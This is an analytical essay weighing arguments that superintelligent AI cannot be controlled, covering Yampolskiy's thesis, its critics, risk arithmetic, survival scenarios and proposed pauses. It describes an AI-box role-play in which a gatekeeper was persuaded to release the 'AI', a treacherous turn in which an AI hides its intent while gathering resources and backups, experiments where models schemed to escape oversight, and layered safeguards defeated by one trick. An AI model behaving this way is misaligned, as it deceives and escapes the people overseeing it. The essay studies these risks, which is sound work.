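Caleb Rudnick's *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (2019), a philosophy paper written before Yampolskiy's preprint, makes the even stronger claim that no possible world contains humans who control a superintelligence. To control a superintelligence, someone must limit what it can do. Rudnick claims that anyone who does this must be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, which is by definition more intelligent than every human.

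The argument depends almost entirely on that last claim, which Rudnick knows isn't true of intelligence in general. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, for example, makes infected ants bite onto a leaf high in a tree, where it grows out of their bodies. He therefore limits the claim to superintelligences. He compares controlling one to playing chess against the program AlphaZero, which nobody can beat fairly without being as good as it is. He also cites two role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky, acting as an AI locked in a box, persuaded a gatekeeper to let him out using only text messages. These are reasons to think control would be hard, but they provide little evidence about every possible world. Unlike a chess player facing AlphaZero, designers also have a chance to shape what their opponent wants before the game starts.

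Rudnick considers the objection that people could give an AI a goal before it became superintelligent, and that it might keep that goal because a change would look bad by its current standards. Yudkowsky and Bostrom illustrate this with Gandhi, who would not press a button that made him willing to kill. Rudnick also considers a superintelligence that consents to a limit. He replies that neither case is "significant" control, which has to come from human intervention and last as long as the system does. The AI could withdraw its consent, or a cosmic ray could alter its goals.

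This reply sets a stricter standard for control but still leaves a gap in the proof. Some possible world surely contains an AI that happens to keep its human-given goal for as long as it exists, so the limit does last. Rudnick objects that nobody could know in advance that it would, but that is a claim about what people can know, which is much weaker than the claim that control is logically impossible. A cosmic ray could also undo a limit set by a controller as intelligent as the AI, yet Rudnick allows that such a controller might succeed.

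Other philosophers would lower the standard instead. Sven Nyholm, who has discussed Yampolskiy's car example, describes a dilemma about humanoid robots: losing control of them might be unsafe, but complete control over something that resembles a person seems wrong. One response is that people should want considerable control over robots or anyone else, not complete control. Considerable control is extensive and robust enough for the situation. For example, the head of a research project can insist on deadlines without deciding how colleagues spend their weekends.

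If considerable control is enough, a proof that complete control is impossible does not show that superintelligent AI cannot be adequately controlled. But "robust enough for the situation" does not specify how much control a situation requires. Yampolskiy would say that only complete control is robust enough where human survival is at stake.

### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on anyone who says the control problem is solvable. Ideally, he wants a constructive proof, one that shows how to solve it. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), which he wrote with the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt, also appeals to the precautionary principle. Yampolskiy and Hunt argue that companies should have to show that their AI products are safe, rather than public advocates having to show that they are unsafe.

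The demand on companies is a policy about who should bear a risk. It makes sense whether or not control is possible, so it doesn't settle who is right about the control problem. Someone who says control is possible needs to give reasons, and so does Yampolskiy when he says no safe design exists, because the lack of a proof for either claim doesn't prove the other.

Yampolskiy's own paper contains two of the best replies, both from Yudkowsky. The first is that a claim of impossibility covers every possible design, including human beings, "some of whom are nice and wish they were nicer". The second is that an impossibility proof would have to show either that an AI cannot repeatedly modify itself and keep its decision-making knowably stable, or that programmers cannot knowably tie its decisions to the outcomes they intend. In either case, the proof would have to show that even a low total chance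 of failure is unachievable. Such a proof would be far more damaging than one about complete control, because it would exclude probabilistic safety too. Yampolskiy quotes this specification, but his "Disobey!" argument does not come close to meeting it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that people usually either solve clean algorithmic problems within ten years or prove them impossible, and that early failures are weak evidence of difficulty. Yampolskiy objects that optimists offer only opinions, sometimes with probabilities attached. One he quotes, Tobias Baumann, put the chance of successful alignment at about 80%, partly because only one approach has to work. Baumann's figure is an opinion, but a proof that certainty is unattainable doesn't contradict it.

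Christiano's argument gets weaker as the years pass without a solution. Ellen uses this in a later LessWrong post, *The Control Problem*, asking whether two decades of work have made the problem look less impossible or have only uncovered more sub-problems with partial solutions at best. Ellen quotes Leonardo da Vinci mocking people who sought perpetual motion, then Yampolskiy saying that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable.

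Ellen's own argument differs from Yampolskiy's and comes from Forrest Landry, a philosopher of design. Ellen distinguishes an AI that does not want to kill people from a guarantee that the long-term chance of AI destroying the conditions for life stays acceptably low, which is a more careful standard than 100% certainty. The argument is that machines thrive in conditions that would kill humans, such as the extreme heat used to make computer chips, and that no control method could restrain most of the physical side effects of their parts. Side effects that helped the machinery survive and spread would become more common through a kind of natural selection, whatever goals the machines began with. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen describes a research field for checking the premises and reasoning of such arguments, for any AGI and any method of control.

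A LessWrong commenter liked this ecological way of thinking but felt calling it a proof of unsolvability made it less valuable. The commenter suggested that machines could move elsewhere in the solar system, and that restraint can last for generations, as it has among Hindus who do not eat cows. Ellen answered that selection would favour the machines that stayed, and that examples from human society don't carry over to self-sufficient machinery. The commenter thought these considerations could at best show that the problem was unsolvable in practice. Ellen replied that this would be reason enough to restrict AI development. Yampolskiy could say the same about his own proposals, but he would then rely on a judgement about risk instead of a proof.

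## If control cannot be guaranteed, does catastrophe follow?

The lack of a guarantee that AI can be controlled does not show how large the risk is. Engineering never offers certainty, and regulators accept a small chance of a meltdown when they license nuclear reactors. Even a machine likely to run safely for a million years lacks a guarantee, as does one likely to fail tomorrow. Lex Fridman put a version of this objection to Yampolskiy in 2024. He accepted that nobody can prove a sufficiently complex program completely safe, but asked how much damage AI systems had done.

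### "No such thing as partial safety"

Yampolskiy replies that extinction is a special case. Where existential impacts are possible, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Someone whose bank details leak can get a new credit card, but nobody can replace humanity. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that 90% safety would not be enough, even for trillions of dollars of benefit, because people would be staking everything they have.

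Small differences in the probability of survival matter, even though humanity either survives or doesn't. If partial safety were worthless, nobody would have a reason to prefer a 1% chance of extinction to a 99% chance. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, points out that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Gowers, a mathematician, was explaining why his colleague Jacob Tsimerman had founded an institute for mathematical work on AI safety.

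Yampolskiy doesn't believe that catastrophe must follow if control cannot be guaranteed. Von Wendt and Ellen's summary of his paper says that people can make AI safer "in proportion to our efforts", which is much better than doing nothing. His slogan is more reasonable as a judgement about how much risk to accept. People learned to make cars safer by studying crashes, but they could not learn from an extinction, so the acceptable risk should be far lower. This argument doesn't establish how large the risk is.

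Yampolskiy also has an argument that doesn't depend on estimating the risk. Fridman observed that Americans accept 30,000 to 40,000 road deaths a year for the benefits of driving. Yampolskiy answered that nobody can make this trade for superintelligence, because nobody knows how many people it would kill. He argues that building it would be an experiment on eight billion people, who cannot give informed consent to something they don't understand. This is a good reason for caution, but if superintelligence is too unpredictable for anyone to weigh the risks, then nobody can know the risk of doom precisely enough to put it at 99.9%.

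### The 99.9% estimate

The press often attributes that figure to Yampolskiy. Altchek, in *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out* (2024), reported that he had told Fridman there was a 99.9% chance of extinction within a hundred years. Fridman had asked him how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilisation in that time, and Yampolskiy answered with his comparison to a perpetual motion machine, without giving a number. Fridman put Yampolskiy's estimate at "99.99 and many more nines percent" in the introduction. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gives the estimate as 99.999999%. VladTV used 99.9% in its June 2026 headline, but the text below does not quote him giving that figure. When Yampolskiy said "99.9" to Fridman, he was talking about how close formal verification can get to certainty.

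All these figures are far above most others. Altchek cites a survey of 2,700 AI researchers, which put the chance of extinction at 5%, and Elon Musk's estimate of 10–20%.

Suppose the 99.9% estimate is right and the risk is the same every year. If r is the yearly risk, the chance of surviving a century is (1 − r)^100. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives a yearly risk of about 6.7%. Raising the total to 99.999999% raises the yearly risk to only about 17%, so the extra nines matter less than they seem to, and much less than whether the risk stays constant.

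| Yearly risk | Total risk over 100 years |
|---|---|
| 6.7% every year | 99.9% |
| 6.7% at first, then a tenth lower each year | about 49% |
| 6.7% at first, then half as much each year | about 13% |

All three cases start with the same danger, and the yearly risk never reaches zero in any of them. They are therefore all compatible with a result showing that complete control is impossible. Such a result cannot settle the dispute, which is about whether the risk falls as methods improve, and how fast.

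### Does every security system eventually fail?

The same arithmetic applies to Yampolskiy's thesis that every security system eventually fails. If the yearly risk never drops below some fixed level above zero, failure is certain given enough time. If the risk falls fast enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite total, the system may never fail. In the last row of the table, the system has about an 87% chance of never failing.

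In support of the thesis, Yampolskiy told Fridman that verification never reaches 100%, so a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will still go wrong. Such a system would make about 3 × 10^18 decisions. If each had an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of failure, the system would fail about three million times.

But the chance that a proof is wrong does not grow the longer the program runs. If engineers are 99.9% sure of a proof that a program never does a certain thing, they are 99.9% sure about all its decisions together. Yampolskiy's point about self-modification is better, because a system that keeps rewriting itself may lose the property they proved.

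He also compares safety measures to a fence, which an intruder can climb, tunnel under or walk around. According to von Wendt and Ellen, he claims that making AI safe amounts to perfectly securing every computer system in the world, and that this is impossible. Yet he grants that banks and casinos are secure enough to stay in business. They suffer fraud and theft all the time but survive because most failures are small.

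Yampolskiy answers that the damage grows with capability. He argues that a faulty tic-tac-toe program only loses a game, but a system that can affect all of humanity will do damage on that scale. This is true of the worst failure, but a typical one can be much milder. Pilots can crash planes, but most of their mistakes don't cause a crash. For catastrophe to follow, the system must also fail in a way that people cannot correct, and we can't infer how often that happens from the general rule about security.

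### Will the risk fall?

Yampolskiy thinks safety is falling further behind capability. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that developers can make a system more capable by spending more on computing, but that a safety organisation with ten times the money would not produce ten times the safety. He said he could name ten breakthrough papers in machine learning but would struggle to name ten equally important ones in safety, where researchers tend to propose a toy solution and discover ten new problems. He expects defenders to keep up for a while and then lose, because an attacker needs only one way in.

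He also thinks that a good record proves little. A test can reveal that an AI lies, but it cannot show that the AI will never lie. A system might behave well for years while it gathers resources and makes backups of itself, then turn on people once it is strong enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. In that case, the measured risk could fall every year until the disaster. Yampolskiy also doesn't expect smaller accidents to make people careful. He compares them to vaccines, because after an accident that kills twelve people, everyone sees that humanity is still here and carries on.

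Fridman, who said he was partly playing devil's advocate, objected that capability grows gradually. He did not see how a system that helps people write emails could be followed, without any warning, by one that ends civilisation. He argued that people would learn what kinds of danger to expect and build defences. He called this "an engineering problem" and said that humanity has repeatedly got itself out of trouble.

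Yampolskiy replied that developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and that it could become dangerous during training. He said he could accept a timescale of decades instead of years. Fridman pointed out that this would also give people decades to develop safety tools. Yampolskiy said there had been almost no progress so far and he saw no reason to expect better results later.

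Fridman and Yampolskiy were both extrapolating, and a treacherous turn would make the gradual warnings Fridman expected unreliable. But Yampolskiy's evidence shows that safety research had made little progress by 2024, not that progress is impossible.

More recent evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptably low. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes several layers of protection, including isolated environments for research models and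 close monitoring of models that staff use. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

This is partial control, and adding layers can strengthen it. If three layers each fail one time in ten, and independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But a clever enough system might defeat them all with the same trick, so the failures would not be independent. OpenAI's measures are evidence that developers can restrict current systems, but not that the same measures would hold a superintelligence, so they don't refute Yampolskiy.

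Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Their doubts suggest that, as Yampolskiy predicted, partial control is not keeping pace with capability. But they concern particular models and the methods available in 2026, so they cannot show that no method will ever work. Holding a model back is also a form of partial control, though Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

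### Losing control and surviving

Even a complete loss of control might not kill anyone. Yampolskiy told Fridman that people might end up like animals in a zoo, alive and safe but deciding nothing. He listed this alongside extinction, suffering so bad that people wish they were dead, and a loss of purpose when machines do every job better. He calls the last of these ikigai risk, after the Japanese word for a reason to live.

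Yampolskiy concedes that losing control need not mean existential risk. This is consistent with the summary by von Wendt and Ellen, which describes an "almost guaranteed event with potential to cause an existential catastrophe", because the almost guaranteed event is a misaligned AI, which only might cause a catastrophe. Yampolskiy still needs to estimate how likely it is to do so.

The probability of extinction from uncontrolled superintelligence is the product of three probabilities: that someone builds it, that people then lose control, and that they then die out. For the product to reach 99.9%, each of the three must be at least 99.9%. Even if the uncontrollability thesis is right and loss of control is certain, a 1% chance that the AI keeps people alive would hold the total to at most 99%. So would a 1% chance that nobody builds it. People might also stop at the limited-risk equilibrium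 that Yampolskiy describes.

Yampolskiy's 99.9% estimate fits his writings better if it covers more than extinction. Fridman asked him about the destruction of civilisation, which might include a human zoo. But the estimate would still leave only one chance in a thousand for all the ways he could be mistaken combined. When Fridman asked what might prove him wrong, Yampolskiy suggested a disaster that stopped the production of advanced chips, or a new kind of AI without the problems he describes, and added that he had been wrong before.

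### Hard but not impossible

Someone can expect disaster without believing that control is impossible. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that humanity is on course for extinction, but he denies that alignment is impossible in principle. He thinks people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that work, could probably build an aligned superintelligence within months. He also does not require certainty, and would accept an AI that could do the work needed to head off the danger and had less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He expects disaster because he thinks people are not on track to meet even that standard, and that they cannot learn by trial and error if the first serious error kills everyone.

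The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, also ties its forecast to timing. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. That forecast could change if researchers found better methods or had more time, whereas Yampolskiy argues that no method would be good enough. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's older opinion that the problem is probably solvable, but nobody will get around to solving it in time.

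### Survival stories

Failed alignment is also only one of several things that must go wrong for catastrophe to follow. In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne set out the others. They start from a simple argument for doom, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways one of these premises could be false.

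In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research into extremely powerful AI. If alignment succeeds, powerful systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. If oversight succeeds, people can reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity.

Humanity dies out only if all four stories fail. If each had a 90% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones had failed, the risk would be 0.9^4, or about 66%. A risk of 99.9% would require an average failure chance of about 99.975% per story. Yampolskiy's thesis, if true, would rule out lasting oversight and perhaps alignment, but it would leave both plateaus open, including the ban he is campaigning for.

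Rory Svarc objected that conflict need not end in destruction, since states with opposing goals rarely wipe each other out. In a later reply to critics in *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen and colleagues said that states deter one another because they have comparable power, and that humans might be unable to deter a far stronger AI. They added that their arguments do not prove that alignment will fail, but give reason to think it is less likely to succeed. As evidence, they cited experiments in which leading models schemed to escape oversight or pretended to have adopted new values. These experiments give some support both to Yampolskiy's fear of deception and to Fridman's prediction that researchers would catch AI systems deceiving people.

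Another critic, Leonard Dung, pointed out that the list might be incomplete, in which case it gives only an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this in principle, though they doubted that they had overestimated the risk by much. They also accepted his suggestion of a fifth story, in which many superintelligent systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the rest.

Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the point with a simple model. Let p be the chance that a superintelligence is aligned. If there is only one, humanity survives with probability p. If there are many and they bargain, roughly a share p of them will be aligned and will control a similar share of the world's resources, which may be enough for humanity to survive. This challenges Yampolskiy's assumption that several superintelligences would be harder to make safe than one. But Cappelen and colleagues warn that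 the systems might fight instead of bargaining, that the misaligned ones might still be able to destroy humanity easily, or that alignment might make a system weaker than its rivals.

### Safety for a limited time

von Wendt and Ellen summarise Yampolskiy's conclusion as the claim that people cannot "permanently" control something more intelligent than they are. A safety method may not need to be permanent, however. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century but less than 10% over a decade, so a temporary method could be useful if a better one will soon replace it.

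Scalable oversight takes this approach, and Cappelen and colleagues count it as a form of their oversight story. Developers use each AI they have aligned to test a more capable successor, so no single method has to last forever. As in his regress argument, Yampolskiy calls this a catch-22, because developers would already need proof that the first system was safe. He adds that it would work if aliens gave us a well-aligned superintelligence to start with.

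The catch disappears if the first system only has to be probably safe, but the risk of failure can then accumulate with each handover. If each of twenty handovers had a 99% chance of success, all twenty would succeed about 82% of the time. Later handovers might be riskier because the systems would be more capable, or safer because the AI testing them would also be more capable. Researchers can investigate how the risk would change, but they can't determine it from Yampolskiy's theorems.

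### Defeatism and the decision not to build

Critics also accuse Yampolskiy of defeatism, arguing that safety research looks pointless if nobody can control superintelligence. He replies that mathematicians did not give up after Gödel's incompleteness results, and that limits on control should make safety researchers work harder.

The analogy with Gödel's theorem helps Yampolskiy's critics more than it helps him. Gödel showed that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind can settle every question in arithmetic. Mathematicians carried on because the questions they could settle were still worth settling. Safety researchers have the same reason to carry on only if partial safety is worth having, which Yampolskiy's slogan denies. His claim that any work on safety is a good idea while development continues is easier to defend. But he also worries that such work could backfire, because making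 a system easier for people to explain may also make it easier for the system to improve itself.

Yampolskiy wants people not to build superintelligence at all, rather than resign themselves to catastrophe. He thinks narrow systems could provide most of the benefits, and that the people running AI companies, who are already rich, have little to gain from taking the risk. The pause he proposed to Fridman would end once developers could show certain safety capabilities, so development could resume if his critics were right.

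This argument does not depend on the 99.9% figure. Yampolskiy asked Fridman what probability he would assign to being wrong, and suggested that even 10% was too much with all of humanity at stake. Many people who reject the uncontrollability thesis could agree. But the proposed pause is less neutral than it sounds, because its length depends on the test for ending it. The capabilities he listed include explaining everything about a system and predicting all its intermediate steps. If he means this literally, a system with a very low risk could still fail the test, and the pause would be permanent even if his critics were right.

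A ban would also have to work. Yampolskiy supports regulation because it slows companies down, but he calls much of it "security theater" and fears that anyone may eventually be able to train a dangerous model on a desktop computer. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that a ban in Europe would achieve much if the United States and China carried on. They suggest that campaigners could use an AI accident to win support for a ban, whereas Yampolskiy compares accidents to vaccines, implying that they would make people complacent. Cappelen and colleagues also warn that a ban will become harder as societies come to depend on AI.
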